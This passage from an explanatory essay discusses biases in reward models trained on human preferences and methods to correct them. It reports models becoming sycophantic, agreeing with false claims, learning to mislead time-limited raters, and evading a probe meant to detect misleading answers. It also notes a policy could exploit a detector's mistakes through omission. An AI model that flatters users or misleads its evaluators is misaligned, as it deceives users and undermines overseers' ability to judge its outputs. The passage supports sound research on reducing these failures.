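Despite these problems, training on human preferences has made assistants far more useful. Citing only people's preference for the trained models as evidence would be circular, but Bai and colleagues also tested their models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reading and reasoning. When the models answered without examples, preference training improved the average results of those with 13 and 52 billion parameters but made small models worse. It also made models fine-tuned on code better at programming and the larger models more truthful on TruthfulQA.

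The biases are also smaller than the worst examples suggest. Most of the preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured is weak or justified, and OpenAI's main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy before the GPT-4o update.

The most practical defence of human comparisons is that nothing else covers open-ended help, which programs can't check. Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy comes from human preferences, so their results support using written rules or AI oversight instead. But replacing raters with AI judges doesn't automatically remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges turn values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony into rubrics, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the judges' scores. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the rubrics emphasised these values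 than when they suppressed them. The effect was modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. Still, someone has to tell an AI judge what to reward, and telling it to reward supportiveness can cause some of the same problems as relying on human approval.

Keeping human preferences therefore seems reasonable, provided that developers correct their known biases and help raters notice what they would otherwise miss.

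### Correcting the score

If developers can measure a bias, they can try to remove it from the reward. Singhal and colleagues tested several ways to do this for length. The most direct was to balance the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT's comparisons, this removed the link between length and score, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. That is little better than guessing, which suggests that most of what the model had learned was tied to length.

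Augmenting the training data worked better. It cut the correlation between length and score from 0.72 to 0.35 and raised accuracy slightly to 62.5%. Rescaling the rewards during reinforcement learning on WebGPT's data also helped. It shortened the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and AI judges rated the two models' answers about equally. However, no method worked on all three datasets, and penalizing length sometimes stopped the model from learning at all.

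Giving the reward model the answer's length as an extra input, as Oprea and Bâra did, improves its predictions of raters' choices, but the model still reproduces the bias in those choices. The main benefit is that developers can see how much length contributes to a score and decide whether to keep that contribution.

Sharma and colleagues reduced sycophancy by adding an exchange to each conversation before Claude 2's reward model scored it. In the exchange, the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. Reranking answers with these scores produced less sycophantic results than reranking with the ordinary scores, so the reward model must already have contained some information about truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully use. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer with the highest ordinary score, out of 4,096 from a model instructed to be sycophantic, was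 sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have picked a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because for some misconceptions the model never produced a truthful one.

Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. They subtract a penalty from answers that endorse a false claim:

penalty = λ × log (average e^(score/λ) for agreeing answers / average e^(score/λ) for corrections)

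If this is negative, no penalty is needed. In the vitamin C example, the penalty is 0.2, equal to the gap, and the policy goes back to agreeing 20% of the time. Of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits.

The researchers haven't trained a model with this penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the score reduced sycophancy under reranking. The penalty leaves the starting model's own sycophancy in place, and it depends on a detector that can recognise both agreement and false claims. That is feasible for a question about vitamin C, but for a quarrel between friends the detector would have to determine who was right. The policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example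 by endorsing a claim through what it leaves out.

### Helping raters judge

Correcting a score can't help with an error that nobody has noticed, so developers also need raters who notice more. Giving raters more time may not be enough. In Wen and colleagues' passage task, the task-specific reward model had learned from people who judged without a time limit, yet the language model trained on its scores still became much better at misleading readers who had three minutes.

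Choosing different raters, or asking them a different question, may help more. The preference for agreement was much weaker in Community Alignment than in the other two datasets, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters. They also suggest checking whether the data favour agreement in the cases where users most need correcting, and rebalancing the data if so. But the datasets differ in their questions, answers and instructions as well as their raters, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the weaker preference.

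AI models could also help raters find mistakes, either by critiquing an answer or by debating each other. The first experiments, mentioned earlier, had mixed results, but later ones look better. Wen and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers, and McAleese and colleagues found that AI critics helped people catch bugs in code.

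An assistant that helps raters find ordinary mistakes may help less with mistakes that training has made convincing. Wen and colleagues point out that few studies of assisted judgement have tested this, and their own attempt to detect misleading answers is a good reason for caution. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Their probe did little better than chance on programs from their model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.
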